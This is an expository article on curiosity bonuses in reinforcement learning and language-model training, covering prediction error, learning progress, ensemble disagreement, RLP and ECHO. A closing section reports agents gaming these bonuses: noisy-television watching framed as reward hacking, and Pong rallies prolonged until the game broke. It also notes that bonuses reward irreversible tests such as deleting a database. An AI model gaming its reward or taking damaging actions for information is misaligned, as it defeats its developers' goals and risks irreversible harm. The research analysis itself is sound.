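The bonus in Burda and colleagues' study is, in its general form, −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ), where x is what the agent observes. This is log-loss on the next observation, used as a reward instead of a penalty. An agent that maximises it can get stuck in front of noise, just as a predictor that minimises log-loss on data it chooses can get stuck in a dark room. If the result of an action is random, even a perfect model has an expected loss equal to the entropy of the result, so the agent keeps receiving the bonus. With 100 equally likely channels, the agent gets 4.6 nats for every press of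 the remote control, but it gets only 0.69 nats, once, for testing the switch.

Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment in a nine-room maze, with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the reward, while agents with one usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned the route with enough training.

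Features trained to predict the agent's action did not solve the problem. They can ignore leaves moving in the wind, but not a television picture that depends on the agent's actions. Random network distillation, another popular bonus, measures how badly one network predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network on the same image. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, but white noise keeps producing unfamiliar images. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent carried the television through a maze and could watch it at any time, and the noise earned the highest bonuses.

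Burda and colleagues note that a model will also keep making errors on a source that isn't random if it is too weak to learn the pattern or lacks the relevant information. A language-model agent with a command line always has a noisy television available, since a single command can print endless random numbers.

### Learning progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed paying for prediction error in 1990 and a remedy for its main flaw a year later. The remedy is to pay for improvement:

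bonus = loss before learning − loss after learning

For the switch, this is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 nats. For the fair coin it is zero, because the loss is 0.69 both before and after. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) generalises the idea to the number of bits an agent saves when it finds a shorter description of everything it has observed. A dark room and a screen of white noise are then equally boring, since the agent can't improve its description of either. A 1995 version measured the change in the agent's beliefs as the KL divergence between the new and old beliefs. The average of this divergence over possible results is the expected information gain.

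Measuring progress is harder than measuring error because it requires comparing the same model at two different times. Hou and colleagues train a second network to estimate how large the prediction model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is this estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the bonus is at least proportional to the information gain and is zero exactly when the agent learns nothing. They don't prove that a larger bonus always means more information.

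Progress can also be a poor guide to what an agent should study next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that an agent can calculate most measures of progress, including information gain after an observation, only after making the effort. They ask whether past progress predicts future progress, and prove in an idealised model that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Simulations of three simple computing systems matched this result. That pattern would justify giving up on noise after a while, but also on a hard problem that requires long work before any progress is visible.

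### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five prediction models from different starting parameters and on different random samples of the agent's experience. The bonus for an action is the variance of their predictions:

bonus = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

where fᵢ is the prediction of model i, f̄ is the average prediction and k is the number of models. Where the agent has little experience, the models make different guesses and the bonus is high. With enough experience of a noisy television, they all learn to predict the average image. The average is a bad prediction of any single image, so the prediction error stays high, but the models agree and the bonus disappears.

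If the noise has variance σ² and each model has averaged n independent observations of it, prediction error stays near σ² while disagreement falls roughly as σ²/n. After 100 observations, disagreement is about 1% of the noise variance. The agent still wastes some time at the television, and more if the noise is strong.

The formula doesn't contain the next observation, so the agent can calculate the bonus before it acts. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained a robot arm directly on the bonus, without the trial-and-error estimates of ordinary RL. After 700 interactions, about 67% of its actions touched objects it had not seen in training, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent trained on prediction error.

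Measuring disagreement also takes more computation, because it requires several models. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists 26.5 million parameters for the set of models in its comparison and 2.65 million for a single model. If all the models make the same mistake, their predictions agree, so the agent has no incentive to discover it.

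Hou and colleagues compared several bonuses in a task about driving a car up a hill. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, one extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. This table gives averages over five runs:

| Bonus | Regions visited, no noise | Regions visited, with noise |
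|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

In the test without noise, prediction error worked almost as well as disagreement and better than learning progress, so that test alone would not have revealed prediction error's flaw. With noise, the difference between disagreement and learning progress was smaller than the variation between runs of learning progress.

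### Paying a language model for different answers

For a language model, an "action" may be a whole solution to a problem, and almost every solution is a new string of words. Counting exact repeats would be useless. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead compare responses by the model's internal activations. They average the last layer's activations over all tokens of a response, reduce the result to a vector h of 512 numbers, and calculate

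bonus(h) = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

The vectors hⱼ belong to the earlier responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse defined. If λ = 1 and every vector has length 1, a response whose vector points in a new direction gets a bonus of 1, and one whose vector points in the same direction as those of n earlier responses gets 1/(1 + n). The bonus therefore works like a visit count that treats similar responses as visits to the same place.

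Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without any training. A model wrote a large pool of responses to each problem, and the method repeatedly chose the response with the highest bonus to check next, while the baseline chose from the same pool at random. With Qwen2.5-14B, the bonus made checking at least 50% more efficient on two sets of mathematics problems, a programming test and a number puzzle. The gains were largest on hard problems. Weak models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their activations don't reliably show which solutions really differ.

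This reduces the number of checks but not the amount of text generated, because the model must generate the whole pool first. It is therefore most useful when checks are expensive. In a protein design experiment, it reduced the average number of candidates examined before finding a plausible one from 240 to 6.7. The experiment used software scores instead of laboratory tests, so it doesn't show how many of the proteins would work.

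In the second part of the study, Tuyls and colleagues added the bonus to the reward in RL. Each response's reward was its correctness score plus β times its bonus relative to the other responses in its group. They compared this method with plain GRPO, with a variant that gives more reward for correct answers to which the model assigned low probability, and with the base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Plain GRPO did worse than the base model when both had many attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The model trained with the bonus matched or beat the base model. On 30 competition problems, it needed 80 attempts per problem to match what plain GRPO achieved in 256. The variant that rewards unlikely answers did slightly better than the bonus on these problems below 64 attempts and worse above.

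The trained model's responses were also less likely under the original model than GRPO's were. Tuyls and colleagues take this as a sign that RL went beyond sharpening. Unusual phrasing would also make responses less likely, so the results with many attempts are better evidence. The bonus resets with every batch, so a model can earn it repeatedly for the same variety of answers, whether or not it learned anything from them.

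### Paying for thoughts about recorded text

Two methods from 2025 bring RL into pretraining itself. In reinforcement pretraining, which Dong and colleagues proposed, a model reasons about a passage of ordinary text and then names the next token. It earns a reward if its answer matches the record. The reward in *RLP*, which is how much the reasoning improves the prediction, has the formula

reward = log P(next token | text so far, thought) − log P(next token | text so far)

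Suppose the text says "17 × 23 =" and the model gives the correct continuation a probability of 0.2 without reasoning, but 0.9 after working it out. The reward for the reasoning is the gain in log-probability, ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 nats.

*RLP* also uses the term information gain, but its reward measures how much a thought helps a network with limited computing power use information already in the text. For example, the text "17 × 23 =" determines the answer, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would gain nothing by writing out the steps. If the next token gives the result of a fair coin toss, no thought can receive an average reward above zero under *RLP*, and no guess can be right more than half the time under Dong and colleagues' reward.

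Both methods give a model an incentive to explore its own reasoning, but neither lets the model take an action that could reveal a fact missing from the text.

### Learning from the terminal's replies

In ordinary RL for agents, the loss leaves out the tokens that the environment returns. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, put them back for agents that work on a command line:

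L = L_GRPO(commands) + λ · L_env(terminal output)

The second term is ordinary cross-entropy on the file listings, error messages and test results that followed the agent's own commands. Failed attempts contain plenty of this output, so the model can learn from them even when every attempt in a group fails and GRPO provides no training signal. The method needs no extra attempts, because the model already computes the necessary probabilities.

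Shrivastava and colleagues trained three models with GRPO alone and with ECHO, using the same tasks. One of the three had first learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations. The table shows the success rate on a single attempt, for 100 held-out tasks of the same kind as those in training and for the harder TerminalBench-2.0:

| Starting model | Held-out tasks, GRPO | Held-out tasks, ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0, GRPO | TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO |
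|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | 63.5% | 73.1% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

On the held-out tasks, ECHO without demonstrations did as well as GRPO with them. The doubled scores on TerminalBench-2.0 are based on few successes. In five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the larger model went from 23 successes to 48, and the model with demonstrations went from 34 to 35.

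The models did learn how terminals behave. On recorded runs of a larger model, the 14-billion-parameter model's loss on terminal output fell from 0.24 to 0.07 per token for the familiar kind of task, and by less for other kinds. Training with GRPO alone hardly changed the loss.

In a further test, Shrivastava and colleagues switched off the task reward and continued training only on the terminal's replies. At best, the agent gained 10 percentage points on tasks that involve writing Python scripts and lost 3.9 points on another set. They suspect the feedback explains the difference, because a Python error message often indicates what the agent should change next.

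ECHO's added loss trains the agent to predict the terminal's output but treats that output as given, so it doesn't reward a command for producing informative output. The agent learns more from each command but has no new reason to choose informative ones. For the same reason, the loss doesn't directly reward commands with predictable output either. Yet when the researchers raised λ from 0.05 to 0.2, some runs collapsed into useless behaviour whose output was easy to predict. Large updates for prediction may have disturbed the policy, which uses the same parameters, and the repetitive output may then have filled the next round of training data.

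### What a bonus can cost

Any bonus for gathering information can lead an agent to sacrifice task reward. On the last pull of the machine with one uncertain arm, testing B lowers expected reward by 0.1 and yields 0.69 nats of information that the player can no longer use. An agent rewarded for information gain will still test B if β is above 0.14. A smaller β would prevent this but might be too weak to encourage useful tests elsewhere. Ye and colleagues found the same trade-off with their reward for discovering checkpoints, which helped when it was small but did harm when it was large.

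Some tests do damage that can't be undone, and the information bonus doesn't account for it. Testing a switch that might delete a database gives the same 0.69 nats of information as testing one that might turn on a light, so both get the same bonus. The developer has to include the damage in the task reward or block the action. Schmidhuber assumes in his framework that explaining past observations better will help with later tasks, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

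Even harmless tests can lower an agent's score by using extra actions. On ARC-AGI-3, the score for a level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the agent's number of actions, with the result squared, up to a cap. An agent that takes 20% more actions than the baseline therefore gets 69% of the credit.

Agents can also collect bonuses without making progress at the task. When Burda and colleagues had curiosity-driven agents play both sides of the video game Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's software. Long rallies kept producing new situations, and neither side was rewarded for winning the point.

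*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats watching the noisy television as reward hacking, since it increases the bonus but not the value of what the agent knows. One remedy is to pay only for changes in a quantity Φ, such as the current prediction error:

bonus = Φ(after the action) − Φ(before the action)

Over an episode, these bonuses add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. The agent gets a single bonus for turning towards the television, gets nothing more on average while it stays there, and loses that bonus when it turns away. This stops the agent from collecting the bonus forever, though it doesn't make prediction error a better measure of information.

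With language models, a bonus may also reward unusual wording rather than useful information. Tuyls and colleagues' bonus helped with most ways of sampling responses, but not when they made sampling very random. They suspect that incoherent text was scored as novel without containing more correct answers.

The ARC-AGI-3 agent in *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) is meant to choose the action it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, and to stop exploring once its uncertainty is low enough. However, the program measures uncertainty by the length of the passage in which a small language model describes what it doesn't know, so a shorter passage counts as less uncertainty. In one game, this measure rose from 0.38 to 0.83 after the first test. The test may have revealed a real ambiguity, or the model may just have written more.
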